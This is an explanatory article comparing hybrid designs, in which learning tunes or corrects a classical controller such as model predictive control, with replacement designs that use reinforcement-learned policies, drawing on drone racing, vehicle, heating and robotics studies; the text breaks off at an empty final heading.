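# Combining machine learning with classical control and optimisation: learning on top of the optimiser versus learning in its place

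## Two ways to add learning to a controlled system

Combining machine learning with classical control and optimisation means adding a component that learns from data to a system built on an engineered method. This method, called the classical layer, might be a feedback controller that holds a spacecraft's angle during descent, a solver that schedules deliveries, or a rule checker that blocks forbidden commands. A hybrid design keeps the classical layer and uses learning to tune, correct or advise it, or passes learned proposals through it for checking. A replacement design gives the classical layer's job to the learned component.

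The contrast is clearest in control engineering because each side has a standard method, with model predictive control (MPC) for the classical layer and reinforcement learning (RL) for the learned component.

### Optimisation and model predictive control

An optimisation problem consists of decision variables (the quantities to choose), an objective (the number to make as small or as large as possible) and constraints (the conditions an answer must satisfy). Suppose a house needs at least 6 kilowatt-hours of heat over the next two hours. Its heat pump can deliver at most 4 in each hour, and a kilowatt-hour of heat costs 10 cents in the first hour and 30 in the second. If x₁ and x₂ are the kilowatt-hours delivered in the first and second hours, the problem is to minimise 10x₁ + 30x₂ subject to x₁ + x₂ ≥ 6, with x₁ and x₂ both between 0 and 4. The cheapest answer is x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 2, which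 costs 100 cents, compared with 120 for an even split. Any pair that satisfies all the constraints is feasible. If the house needed 9 kilowatt-hours, no pair would be feasible, because the pump can supply only 8 over the two hours.

The heating requirement is a hard constraint, meaning it must always hold. An engineer can soften it by allowing a shortfall and charging a penalty for each missing kilowatt-hour. At a penalty of 20 cents, the solver would leave the house 2 kilowatt-hours short, because second-hour heat costs more than the penalty. At any penalty above 30 cents, it would return the same answer as with the hard constraint, and for the impossible 9 kilowatt-hours it would deliver 8, leaving the house 1 short. With a soft constraint, the solver can always return an answer, but someone has to choose the penalty.

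MPC solves a problem of this kind repeatedly. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, describes the loop in four steps. The controller estimates the system's current state. It then uses a model to find the best sequence of commands over a short future period, the horizon. It applies only the first command, then measures again, shifts the horizon forward and starts over. In the heating example, the controller would deliver 4 kilowatt-hours in the first hour. If a draught then left the house needing 3 more instead of 2, the next solution would supply 3, replacing the old plan for the second hour.

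Replanning does not by itself make a system stable. Lee gives the example of a quantity x that grows by itself, with next value ax + u, where a is greater than 1 and u is the command. Suppose the controller looks one step ahead and minimises ½qx² + ½ru², which penalises the present value of x and the effort. The command cannot change the present value, so the minimising command is always u = 0, and x grows without limit however often the controller replans. If the controller also penalises the next value, by ½s times its square, the system is stable exactly when s > r(a − 1). Designers therefore put much of their effort into choosing the penalty and constraints at the end of the horizon, which stand in for everything after it.

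MPC needs a usable model and enough time to solve an optimisation problem at each step. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, tested both requirements on a detailed simulation of a house in Brussels with a heat pump and floor heating. They fitted their model to two weeks of recorded operation, and it reproduced the room temperature over the following two weeks with a typical error of 0.25 °C. Each decision took about 4 seconds to compute, and at most 6.3 seconds, which is fast enough for a controller that acts every 15 minutes but far too slow for a legged robot. Lee adds that a good average solve time is not enough, because an occasional late solution is based on a state the machine is no longer in.

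### Policies trained by trial and error

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. RL trains a policy, usually a neural network, by trial and error on a numerical reward. For the Brussels house, Liebeskind and colleagues set the reward to minus the energy used, minus a weight times the number of degrees outside the comfort band. This is the same soft-constrained problem as before. The network took 27 numbers as input, including the margins to both temperature limits and weather forecasts up to 12 hours ahead, and returned the compressor setting.

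Training took 1.2 million steps of 15 minutes each, or about 34 years of heating, too long to train on a real system. The researchers instead ran 128 copies of a fast simulator in parallel, and a training run took 10 to 13 minutes on one graphics processor. Once trained, the policy computed each action in 22 microseconds, about five orders of magnitude faster than the predictive controller, because RL does most of its computation before deployment.

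Where no adequate simulator exists, past records can be used instead. In *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026) set out to control the temperature and rotation of plasma in a fusion device, where exploratory mistakes on the real machine are unsafe and costly. They fitted a neural model to about 16,000 past experiments and trained the policy inside it. The archive held smooth measurements reconstructed after the fact, but a live controller gets noisier ones, so they trained a second network to turn archive data into something like the live signal.

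A trained policy is not guaranteed to work in situations outside its training. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) added disturbances to 102 simulated control tasks only after training. On one suite, a system that planned its actions lost 25% of its score, while the fast policy alone lost 35%. On a suite of robot-arm tasks, success fell by 39% and 46%, respectively. The planner used a learned model, so the result supports planning at the moment of decision but provides little evidence about hand-written equations.

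Constraints are the other weak point. A common form of constrained RL adjusts the penalty weight during training until the expected total violation falls below a limit. Because this limit applies to an average over many runs, a policy can meet it and still violate the constraint on every unusually cold morning.

Neither method is better everywhere. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed head-to-head comparisons and found that most studies favoured MPC where a good model was available. The margins were often small, with cost differences under 4% in two studies and 16% in a third. RL did better on some systems with poor models, although those comparisons left out the robust MPC variants built for that situation. A learned policy has also beaten MPC in real drone races.

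### Keeping the classical layer or taking it out

*An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers* (2026) gives an example of replacement, in which a learned policy block takes the place of an electric motor's analytic control law and the surrounding structure stays the same. The same division exists in mathematical optimisation, where *LEAF* (2026) separates networks that map a problem straight to a candidate solution from methods that keep a solver and use learning to speed up its iterations. The direct networks are fast but often don't guarantee that their answers satisfy the constraints. *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026), a tutorial for operations researchers, makes the same distinction.

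A controller labelled RL can still be a hybrid. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) compares MPC and RL controllers that each ran for a month in the same occupied house in Indiana. The RL controller learned a physics-informed model of the house and a reward function inside a predictive-control structure. It counts as a hybrid because it still optimised over a model at each step. Compared with a constant setpoint, MPC saved 18.1% of heat-pump energy and the hybrid saved 20.9%. The 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (4.4 to 30.9% for MPC and 2.6 to 38.3% for the hybrid).

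A hybrid also needs computing time to run its classical layer. *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (2026) put a learned speed-setting component on top of MPC for simulated driving. Each decision took 38 of the available 100 milliseconds, and the optimiser accounted for nearly all of those 38.

Learning can join a classical layer in at least eight ways:

| Coupling | What is learned | What stays classical |
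|---|---|---|
| Tuning a controller | Weights, targets or model parameters in the controller's problem | The optimiser that solves the problem at every step |
| Correcting a controller | An extra command, added to the controller's own | The controller that supplies the base command |
| Filtering by a check | The policy that proposes actions | The safety filter, which passes a safe action and changes an unsafe one |
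| Steering a running engine | Hints or settings for a database or a network | The engine that executes queries or moves traffic |
| Speeding up a solver | Choices inside the search, such as where to start or branch | The solver and its proof that an answer is optimal |
| Advising an algorithm | A prediction about inputs still to come | An algorithm with a limit on its worst-case loss |
| Repairing an answer | A network that proposes a whole solution | The step that turns the proposal into a feasible one |
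| Writing the problem | A language model that turns a description into formal statements | The solver or checker that works on those statements |

The couplings differ in how much harm the learned part can do. In the correcting arrangement, *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a learned command to the classical one. The classical command steadies the system from the first training run, and the learned command only has to make up for model mismatch, the difference between the real system and the controller's model of it. However, Reiter and colleagues point out that a learned correction added after the optimiser has finished can make a safe command unsafe.

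### Guarantees and their conditions

Every guarantee in this field is conditional. The central one for MPC is recursive feasibility: if the controller can find a feasible plan now, it will also find one at the next step. In Lee's argument, each plan must end in a region where a known backup controller can keep the system within its constraints indefinitely. If the model is exact, applying the plan's first command takes the system to the state the plan predicted. The rest of the plan then still satisfies the constraints, and adding one command from the backup controller at the end gives a feasible plan for the next step. With a suitable terminal cost, the new plan's total cost is lower than the previous plan's by at least the cost of the step just taken. The optimal cost therefore keeps falling, and under some regularity conditions the system settles at its target.

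The argument depends on an exact model, fixed constraints, a feasible start and a solver that finishes in time, and any of these can fail in practice. *Learning When to Act* (2026) tested a classical controller that derives its stability limit from an assumed mass. The controller failed when the true mass of a simulated pendulum was 0.7 times the assumed one, because the system moved faster than the limit allowed for. It failed in the same way on a cart balancing a pole. A learned controller with a run-time check stayed stable at every mass tested, by acting more often.

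Sometimes no command can satisfy the constraints. A cart moving at 1 metre per second with a maximum braking rate of 2 metres per second squared needs 0.25 metres to stop. Lee notes that if only 0.15 metres remain, no command keeps the required clearance. The Brussels house has a milder version of this problem. It can start outside its comfort band and has no cooling, so even with exact weather forecasts, the hard-constrained MPC left an average of 4.34 degree-hours of violation per two-week test. Reiter and colleagues also warn that, for general nonlinear problems, no solver can be guaranteed to find even a feasible answer within a fixed time. Such guarantees do exist for convex quadratic problems.

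Engineers can weaken the conditions, but doing so has drawbacks. Robust MPC plans for every disturbance up to a stated size, which usually makes it more cautious, and its protection does not extend to larger disturbances. Stochastic MPC accepts a small probability of constraint violation at each step, but even 1% at every 15-minute step allows an average of nearly one violation a day.

### Four measures that come apart

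Claims that one design is "more reliable" than another often conflate four measures. Stability is whether the system settles and stays near its target. Constraint satisfaction concerns how often, and by how much, the system breaks its limits. Typical performance is the average energy, cost or error. The fourth is how much data training requires.

A stable system can still break a constraint, as when the cart comes smoothly to rest past the clearance line. In the Brussels house, the method with better typical performance was worse at satisfying the constraint. At the same moderate penalty weight, the learned policies used 1 to 2% less energy than MPC but violated the comfort band about twice as much. At a far larger weight, one learned policy violated the band less than the hard-constrained MPC did (3.80 degree-hours against 4.34) but used 35% more energy. Reporting only energy use or only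 comfort violations could therefore make either method look better.

Classical control, and designs that borrow from it, tend to need less data than RL alone. *Computationally efficient Gauss-Newton reinforcement learning for model predictive control* (2025) notes that RL without a model can need more data than an industrial plant can supply, whereas MPC uses existing knowledge of the plant to provide a reasonable starting policy. In the driving study, the hybrid's training loss settled within 200,000 steps, while that of pure RL was still high after 2.5 million. The two losses cover different sets of actions, so the comparison is only suggestive. In the Indiana house, by contrast, the controller labelled RL needed about as much data as MPC, and the team estimated that installing it in another house would take a third less engineering work. However, it also ran the house cooler and drew three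 complaints of discomfort.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* (Fabisch, Laux and colleagues, 2026) compares an industry-standard controller, a pure RL policy and a hybrid that adds learned corrections to the standard controller. Their ranking changes with the measure. Trained only under nominal conditions, the RL policy beat the standard controller in those conditions. It did considerably worse when the vehicle entered at a slightly different angle, but coped better with sluggish flaps, which were also absent from training.

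The team next trained with varied mass, balance and flap response and tested all three designs in 100 sampled conditions. The standard controller completed 79% of the descents, the hybrid 93 to 94% across three training runs, and RL alone 98 to 100%. However, the hybrid best limited large errors in bank angle, the vehicle's roll relative to its direction of flight. The error that only 2% of measurements exceeded was 0.87 to 1.19 degrees with the hybrid, 1.49 to 2.57 with RL alone and 2.35 with the standard controller. The standard controller had the smallest median bank-angle error, at 0.06 degrees against 0.15 or more for both learned designs.

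## Learning that tunes a predictive controller

The behaviour of a predictive controller depends on the weights in its cost function, which engineers usually set by hand. A learned component can set them instead, while the optimiser still computes every command. Most of the evidence for this design comes from drone and car racing, where vehicles run at the limits of their motors or tyres, so poorly chosen weights soon lead to a slow lap or a crash.

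### The objective problem in drone racing

This design is a response to a result that favoured replacing the optimiser with a learned policy. In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) compared a policy trained by RL with two forms of optimal control, the family of methods that includes MPC. The first computed a time-optimal trajectory before the flight, which took hours, and then tracked it with MPC. The second, contouring control, optimised progress along a reference path during the flight. The team flew each controller from 50 random starting positions in two simulators and then on a real drone. The table gives the success rate and average lap time.

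| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | RL policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator, using the model behind all three designs | 44%, 4.92 s | 76%, 5.03 s | 100%, 5.14 s |
| More realistic simulator | 0% | 20%, 5.34 s | 100%, 5.26 s |
| Real drone | 0% | 50%, 5.54 s | 85%, 5.35 s |

The classical methods were slightly faster where their model was nearly right, but failed as model mismatch grew. A time-optimal trajectory uses all the thrust the motors have, so none is left to correct deviations. Earlier teams had slowed both methods down to fly them on real drones. Trajectory tracking with a lower thrust limit finished every lap, but in 6.12 seconds, and a cautiously tuned contouring controller averaged 5.8 seconds.

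To find the cause, Song and colleagues first gave RL and MPC the same objective, following the time-optimal trajectory. MPC followed it more closely in both simulators, so RL was not the better optimiser. Next they trained two RL policies with the same algorithm, one to follow the trajectory and one to make progress towards the next gate. In the realistic simulator, the trajectory policy failed, while the progress policy passed every gate. They concluded that RL won because it optimised a better objective. MPC cannot easily use that objective, because the reward jumps when the drone passes a gate or crashes, and standard solvers need a smooth objective. Engineers therefore give MPC a trajectory or path to follow instead.

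*Race to Recovery*, a 2026 paper on safety systems for cars, also ranks reinforcement learning (RL) as the strongest demonstrated approach to car racing and drifting at the limit of handling, ahead of the best model predictive control (MPC). But if RL's advantage comes from the objective it optimises, a designer could keep MPC's optimiser and learn the objective.

### A network sets the cost, an optimiser picks the command

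Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues (2023), in *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control*, built this hybrid and later extended it. At every control step, four things happen:

1. The controller collects the drone's velocity, its orientation and the relative positions of the corners of the next two gates.
2. A neural network with two hidden layers of 512 units turns these observations into cost coefficients for each step of a short horizon.
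3. The optimiser uses a model of the drone to find the commands that minimise this cost within the limits of the motors.
4. The drone executes the first command, and the cycle starts again.

The cost is quadratic. If zₖ stacks the state and the command at step k of the horizon, the optimiser minimises

J = Σₖ (zₖᵀ Qₖ zₖ + pₖᵀ zₖ).

Each entry on the diagonal of Qₖ sets how steeply the cost rises in one variable, and pₖ shifts the point where the cost is lowest. For a single variable, qz² + pz is smallest at z = −p/(2q). The network can therefore move the target as the drone flies and change how heavily the cost penalises deviations from it.

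Written as a policy, the whole arrangement is

u ~ N(diffMPC(x, Q(s), p(s)), Σ),

where s stands for the observations, x for the drone's state, and diffMPC for the first command of the optimiser's solution. The random noise with covariance Σ lets the drone explore during training. In deployment the noise disappears and the drone flies the optimiser's command as it stands.

The training reward is the distance gained towards the next gate, minus a small penalty for spinning, plus 10 for passing a gate and minus 10 for a collision. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate the reward still to come from each state. The training algorithm then raises the probability of commands that lead to more reward than the critic estimated. This requires calculating how a change in the cost network changes the command, which a solver computes.

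Differentiating through every iteration of the solver is slow and numerically unstable. The usual method relies on the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations that hold at the optimum. They state that no small change of plan lowers the cost any further, that the plan obeys the model, and that each limit is either slack or has a price. This price, the multiplier, measures how much the cost would fall if the limit loosened a little. Let w collect the plan and the multipliers, and θ the cost coefficients, so that the conditions read F(w, θ) = 0. When θ changes slightly, w has to change so that F stays at zero, which gives

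∂w/∂θ = −M⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ, with M = ∂F/∂w.

The backward pass is thus one linear system, however many iterations the solver took.

In a one-step example, a cart is 2 metres from its target, its next position is 2 + u, and the controller minimises q(2 + u)² + u². The best command is u = −2q/(q + 1), so at q = 1 the cart moves 1 metre towards the target. The derivative of the command with respect to q is −2/(q + 1)², or −0.5 at this point. If larger moves earned more reward in training, the algorithm raises q. If the cart can move at most 1.2 metres per step, the command reaches this limit at q = 1.5, where the derivative jumps from −0.32 to zero. A training run that starts at q = 10 therefore gets no gradient from this state.

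### Results of actor-critic MPC

Romero and colleagues compared their hybrid with a network-only policy trained on the same reward and with a conventional MPC that tracked a time-optimal trajectory. They trained in a simple simulator and tested in a more accurate one. On the horizontal and vertical tracks, each controller flew 10,000 times from starting points spread over a cube 3 metres wide. The hybrid and the network-only policy had trained on a cube only 1 metre wide. In the wind test, a force of 1.5 times the drone's weight pushed on it between heights of 10 and 8 metres. None of the controllers had flown in wind before. The table gives success rates and average speeds.

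| Controller | Horizontal track | Vertical track | Vertical track with wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network only | 74.8%, 7.74 m/s | 53.6%, 10.56 m/s | 6.5%, 10.67 m/s |
| Conventional MPC | 64.9%, 4.15 m/s | 72.3%, 4.25 m/s | 0.0%, 6.44 m/s |
| Hybrid | 90.4%, 6.51 m/s | 64.5%, 10.05 m/s | 83.3%, 10.76 m/s |

Conventional MPC scored highest on the vertical track, with 72.3% against the hybrid's 64.5%, but it did so by flying slowly. A drone can push only along its own upward axis, so the fastest way down is to flip over and thrust towards the ground. The MPC could not track a reference that turned the drone upside down, so it used almost no thrust and let the drone fall, at less than half the speed of the learned designs. The two scores therefore come from different manoeuvres.

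The wind result is the most striking, and the optimiser alone cannot explain it, because the conventional MPC also had one and never finished. The network and the optimiser probably each make up for what the other lacks. The network recomputes the cost from wherever the gust has left the drone, while the conventional MPC keeps steering the drone back to a trajectory planned for still air. The optimiser then finds commands that the motors can deliver, which a network without an optimiser would have to learn from examples.

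In another test the team changed the drone after training, varying its mass by up to 27%, its inertia by up to 80% and its rotation-speed limit by up to 40%. They flew each variation from 64 starting points on the SplitS track, where the drone must dive through two gates stacked one above the other. The hybrid succeeded more often than the network-only policy, which Romero and colleagues attribute to the hybrid's dynamics model.

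On the harder vertical and SplitS tracks, the hybrid learned from fewer samples and reached a higher reward than the network-only policy, while on the simple horizontal track the two performed equally well. The hybrid also needed less exploration. On the vertical track, the network-only policy never found the high-reward behaviour when its commands had little noise, but the hybrid did well even at the lowest noise setting. The extended version also used the rest of the optimiser's plan, which MPC normally discards, as extra training data for the critic. On a hovering task with about 2 million samples, this raised the hybrid's reward well above the network-only policy's, most of all when the critic learned from short stretches of experience.

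These advantages nearly disappeared on the real drone. The hybrid lapped the SplitS track in 5.40 seconds with 87.5% success, and the network-only policy in 5.39 seconds with 85.7%. Those rates could come from as few as eight flights for the hybrid and seven for the network-only policy. Both had trained only in simulation, and the hybrid reached 21 metres per second. The gains Romero and colleagues measured for the hybrid are therefore in unfamiliar conditions in simulation.

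### The solver's deadline

The hybrid trains slowly because it solves an optimisation problem every time it acts, and training involves millions of actions. On the SplitS track, the network-only policy trained in 21 minutes, while the hybrid took 11.5 hours with a horizon of only two steps. Horizons of five and ten steps took 22 hours and nearly 40 hours respectively.

The drone needed a new command every 20 milliseconds. With a horizon of two steps, the hybrid took 13.5 milliseconds per decision in flight, compared with 0.5 for the network alone. With a horizon of five, the average rose to 37.5 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 14.5, and the controller would have missed most of its deadlines. The hybrid that flew therefore planned only two steps ahead, and information about anything later could reach the optimiser only through the learned weights. Romero and colleagues found signs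 that the weights do carry this information. In a simplified hovering task, they could predict the weights for the end of the horizon from the curvature of the critic's value estimate, using a single linear layer.

The optimiser enforces limits on the commands but supports no constraints on the state, such as a minimum height or a distance from a gate frame. The drone learns to avoid the frames because collisions reduce its reward in training, just as a network-only policy does. The argument for recursive feasibility does not apply either, because the optimiser does not require the plan to end in a safe region. The method also requires an analytic model of the machine.

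### Faster solvers and smoother gradients

Much of the delay came from the software. *CA-AC-MPC* (Buo, Cammarota and colleagues, 2026) keeps the mathematics but rewrites the solver for graphics processors. The original solver launched a separate small job on the processor for every step of the horizon, and starting these jobs took longer than the arithmetic. The new version launches three jobs per solver iteration, regardless of the horizon's length. On the same computer, the time per decision at a horizon of two fell from 11.6 to 1.26 milliseconds, and training time fell from 2 hours 15 minutes to under 28 minutes. Training the network alone took 16 minutes.

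Once the deadline was no longer a constraint, longer horizons became practical, and up to a point they helped. In simulation, the network-only policy lapped in 5.32 seconds, the hybrid with a horizon of two in 5.26, and the hybrid with a horizon of five in 4.98. At a horizon of ten, a decision still took only about 3 milliseconds, but training did not converge because the network had to output consistent weights for many more steps at once. Buo and colleagues could not compare lap times with the original hybrid because its public code leaked memory and, even after repairs, did not train reliably on their machine. They impose state limits only as soft constraints.

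Zhang, Schwan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Learning of Differentiable MPC Policies on the GPU*, addressed the vanishing gradient in the cart example. The KKT conditions require the product of each limit's slack, ν, and its multiplier, y, to be zero. They set this product to a small positive number, κ, instead. The multiplier then rises gradually as the command approaches its limit, and the gradient fades smoothly instead of jumping. A larger κ gives smoother gradients but a less exact solution. They tested this on a small tracking problem whose best weight was 1.10, starting the search at 0.1 and at 10. The search stalled with little or no smoothing, but with enough smoothing it found 1.10 from both starting points.

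Zhang and colleagues also changed the training algorithm, to one that takes gradients directly through a differentiable simulator and uses each batch of experience once. The algorithm used by Romero and colleagues goes over each batch several times, and it has to solve all the MPC problems again on each pass because the weights have changed. With the same solver, the new algorithm trained a simulated racing controller in 7 minutes on 3.3 million samples, while the older one took 5.35 hours and 13 million samples. The new controller also scored higher, at 0.98 against 0.79 on a scale where 1 means no tracking error.

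Two network-only policies in the same experiment trained in 2.7 and 5.7 minutes and scored 0.72. The comparison somewhat favours MPC because the simulator used the same vehicle parameters as the controller's model. The network-only policies also ran on top of a tracking controller, so they were not pure replacement designs.

The team then drove a full-size Lexus on an oval course with a puddle at the entry or exit of a corner. In training they had varied the grip and added simulated puddles, which neither the network nor the optimiser could observe. The car completed all four trials with the learned weights and spun out in all four with hand-tuned fixed weights. The largest sideslip angle, between where the car points and where it travels, was 3.5 to 4.2 degrees with the learned weights and 35 to 169 degrees with the fixed ones. The learned weights on yaw rate and sideslip had grown about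 a hundredfold on average, which kept the car out of the sliding states from which a puddle could spin it. The reference speed had also risen by about 2 metres per second. The team did not drive a network-only policy on the real car, so the trial shows that tuning beats fixed weights but gives little evidence about replacing the optimiser.

This solver does accept state constraints, such as the edges of the track. But new weights can make a problem infeasible during training, so Zhang and colleagues soften the constraints, as in the heating example.

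Zhang and colleagues' solver builds on the one in *TurboMPC* (Bravo-Palacios, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which ran up to 15 times faster than a leading differentiable solver on an ordinary processor and up to 58 times faster than one on a graphics processor. Bravo-Palacios and colleagues tuned the controller on a full-size car with Bayesian optimisation, which picks each new trial from a statistical model of the earlier ones. The car drove significantly faster than with hand-tuned weights. Bayesian optimisation needs no gradients and suits a handful of parameters, whereas the cost network in the Lexus study had about 82,000. Graphics processors help most when thousands of problems run in parallel. On a single problem, Zhang and colleagues found a conventional solver on an ordinary processor twice as fast as theirs, which matters for a machine that solves one at a time.

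### When a wrong model still gives the best command

The optimiser's model did not include the puddles, and the learned weights compensated for them. A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose a cart should stop at position 0, and its model predicts that the next position is x + u, where x is the current position and u is the command. A steady wind also pushes the cart back by 1, so it actually ends up at x + u − 1. A controller that minimises (x + u)² chooses u = −x, and the cart always stops at −1. If training changes the cost to (x + u − 1)², the controller chooses u = 1 − x and the cart stops at 0, even though the model still omits the wind.

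A theorem set out by Reiter and colleagues makes the point general. Let V*(s) be the lowest expected future cost from state s in the real system, C*(s, a) the lowest expected cost when the first action is a, γ the factor that discounts future costs, and f the controller's model, however wrong. Give the controller the stage cost

C*(s, a) − γV*(f(s, a))

and the terminal cost V*. With a horizon of one step, the two V* terms cancel and the controller minimises C*(s, a), which is what an optimal policy does. Over a longer horizon, the V* terms cancel between neighbouring steps. What remains is C* for the first action plus a penalty for each later action in the plan that is not the best one, so the first command is still optimal. The cancellation works only if V* is finite at the states that the model predicts, and this is the theorem's main condition.

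The theorem proves that a suitable cost exists, but this cost contains V*, and anyone who knows V* has already solved the problem. Experiments are needed to find out whether training gets close to this cost and whether a quadratic cost can represent it. The theorem also doesn't make the predictions correct. In the windy cart example, a constraint that keeps the predicted position above 0 allows a plan with a predicted end position of 0.4, but the real cart stops at −0.6.

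Two experiments from 2026 show the effect under model mismatch. In *Optimal Control with Learned Critics under Unmodeled State Dependencies*, a simulated quadrotor carried a hanging load, and the controller's model was biased and incomplete. Plain MPC made the load swing until it destabilised the quadrotor. With a learned critic added to the cost function, the controller approached more slowly and the quadrotor settled into a hover.

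Vega, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end QP-based policies*, studied a simulated lunar lander whose propellant sloshes in ways its controller cannot observe. They trained the weights of two otherwise identical MPC controllers, one on a single slosh model and the other on a range of them, and tested both on the same 1,000 simulated vehicles. The controller trained on the range had a worst landing error less than a third of the other's. It needed no extra computing time in flight, since only the weights differed.

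Engineers normally fit a controller's model to minimise its prediction error. Reiter and colleagues report that a model gives the optimal policy and value function, V*, when the average of V* over the real next states differs from V* at the predicted next state by the same constant for every state and action. The model with the lowest prediction error meets this condition in deterministic problems and in linear ones with a quadratic cost, and approximately meets it near a steady target. It may not meet the condition when disturbances are strong or the cost has a sharp edge. For example, if gusts scatter a drone evenly around the edge of a gate, the predicted average position may clear the gate while many real flights hit the frame.

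Fitting the model is still more efficient where the physics is well understood and data are scarce. Svedlund, Cronrath and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, estimated the parameters of a simple vehicle model, optimised the speed profile with a classical method and used a feedback controller to correct the remaining errors. Their vehicles used less energy than those driven by two standard RL methods, and learning took at least 100 times fewer time steps. They also found that model-free RL was very sensitive to small dynamics missing from its state, such as the electrical delay in a motor.

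### Stability while the weights change

Each change to the weights creates a new controller, and ordinary RL does not rule out an unstable one. In Lee's example, a quantity x grows by itself. If it grows by half at each step without control, and the control effort has weight r = 1, the loop is stable only when the penalty s on the next value exceeds 0.5. Romero and colleagues bound their weights between 0.1 and 100,000, which keeps each optimisation problem well behaved but does not guarantee a stable loop. A range like this would allow s = 0.3, at which x grows by about 15% at every step.

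Reiter and colleagues describe two ways to do better. The first restricts training to costs that are dissipative. A cost l is dissipative if there is a storage function λ, comparable to stored energy, for which

l(s, a) + λ(s) − λ(s⁺)

is zero at some steady state and grows with the distance from it, where s⁺ is the next state. Along a trajectory the λ terms cancel except at the two ends. The adjusted cost therefore acts as a measure of distance from the steady state, even if the original cost measured energy or money. The falling-cost argument for MPC then applies again, with its usual conditions on the model and the end of the horizon. If every update keeps the cost dissipative, each controller along the way is stable by construction.

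The second way puts robust MPC inside the policy and restricts RL to parameter changes that preserve the robust guarantee. However, hard constraints can bias the gradient estimates in actor-critic training, so the safer controller may be harder to tune.

Both schemes suit parameters that change occasionally. In actor-critic MPC, the network changes the controller's weights at every control step, and switching quickly between controllers can make the loop unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. Romero and colleagues give evidence from flights and simulations but no proof of stability.

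Airaldi (2026), in *Model-based reinforcement learning for predictive control and optimisation*, developed two methods with safety guarantees that hold with a stated probability. One limits the search to MPC policies that the data so far suggest are safe. The other first builds a controller with such a guarantee, then uses RL to improve its performance. Airaldi also applied RL-tuned MPC in simulation to the climate in a lettuce greenhouse and to traffic lights on motorway ramps, where it beat conventional and purely learned controllers on several measures. Airaldi acknowledges that computation is heavy, the right choice of parameters differs from problem to problem, and use on real systems remains limited.

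### Doing without the solver's gradient, or without the solver

*Soft MPCritic* (Banker, Lawrence and Mesbah, 2026) avoids differentiating the solver. Its controller samples many random command sequences, simulates each with a learned model and averages them, giving low-cost sequences the most weight. This requires no derivatives, so the cost may contain jumps such as a fixed penalty for a crash. RL trains only the terminal cost. Training still requires planning at every sampled state, but each search starts from the plan stored the last time, which cut the number of sequences to about a tenth of what the controller uses online. On classical and constrained control tasks, the method did best where the short-horizon sampling controller was inadequate on its own.

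Vega and colleagues show that tuning an optimiser can be hard to distinguish from replacing it. The ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Its output is the solution to a small optimisation problem, finding the non-negative number closest to the input. A ReLU network with one hidden layer is therefore a quadratic program with learned coefficients. They trained such a program to swing up a pendulum on a cart. It contains an optimiser but no model of the cart, so the benefits of a hybrid depend on what the engineer writes into the optimisation problem, such as the dynamics and the motor limits.

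A classical controller can also be used only during training. *MPC-Injection* (Xing, Ree and Plancher, 2026) trained walking robots with a simple reward for matching a target speed. In simulation, a two-legged walker trained with RL alone learned to scoot along on its torso, which earned as much reward as walking. When movements generated by MPC made up a quarter of the training data and the reward stayed the same, the walker learned an upright gait in all five runs with each of two RL algorithms. When they made up half or more of the data, it failed to learn a regular gait.

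A four-legged robot trained in the same way learned to trot in simulation and on hardware. The deployed policy is a plain network, so no solver has to finish by a deadline, but there is no optimiser to enforce a limit while the robot moves. In simulation, the robot recovered from every sideways push of 0.5 metres per second but from none of the pushes of 1.5 metres per second.

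## Learning that adds a correction to a classical controller

A learned component can also leave the controller exactly as it is and add a term to its output. Residual reinforcement learning trains a policy to supply that term. At each step the machine executes

u = u_base(s) + λ · u_res(s),

where s is the observed state, u_base is the base controller's command and u_res is the output of a small neural network. The scale λ caps the size of the correction and is often around 0.1. The base controller stays fixed while RL trains the network.

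The idea of adding a learned correction to a controller predates deep learning. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) traces it to feedback error learning, a method from 1988. In 2018, research groups combined it with deep RL to correct conventional controllers. Much recent work instead corrects a network trained to imitate demonstrations. Those results apply to classical controllers only where the reasoning does not depend on how the base controller was produced.

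### Why a correction needs less data

A policy trained from scratch starts by acting nearly at random, so it learns little from most of its early attempts. If a robot receives a reward only when a peg is in its hole, random movement may never produce one. A classical controller that seats the peg half the time produces rewards from the start of training.

The designer of a residual policy sets the network's last layer to zero, so the first correction is zero and the machine behaves exactly as it did under the classical controller alone. The policy then explores commands close to ones that already work. *Grasp and Motion Planning for Dexterous Manipulation for the Real Robot Challenge* (2021) reports that training improved greatly when the first corrections averaged zero and varied little.

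*Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018) tested learned corrections to a hand-designed controller or MPC on six simulated manipulation tasks with sensor noise, wrong models or miscalibrated controllers. The corrections consistently improved performance, and made it possible to solve long tasks with rare rewards on which RL alone failed. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018) applied the same idea to tasks with friction and unstable objects, and predicts the largest gains where prior knowledge already solves most of the problem.

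Learning a correction can save time on a real robot arm. In *Res-HIL*, Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) trained a base policy on 20 human demonstrations of tasks such as inserting a peg or routing a cable into a socket. They then trained corrections on the robot while a person stepped in to prevent failures. After ten minutes of this training, the corrected policy did better on all five tasks than a method that retrained the whole policy with human help. It also beat imitation policies trained on 100 demonstrations, which took 30 to 60 minutes to collect. Part of this gain comes from using the human interventions as direct examples of the right correction, so the experiment does not isolate the benefit of keeping the base policy.

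### What the bound guarantees

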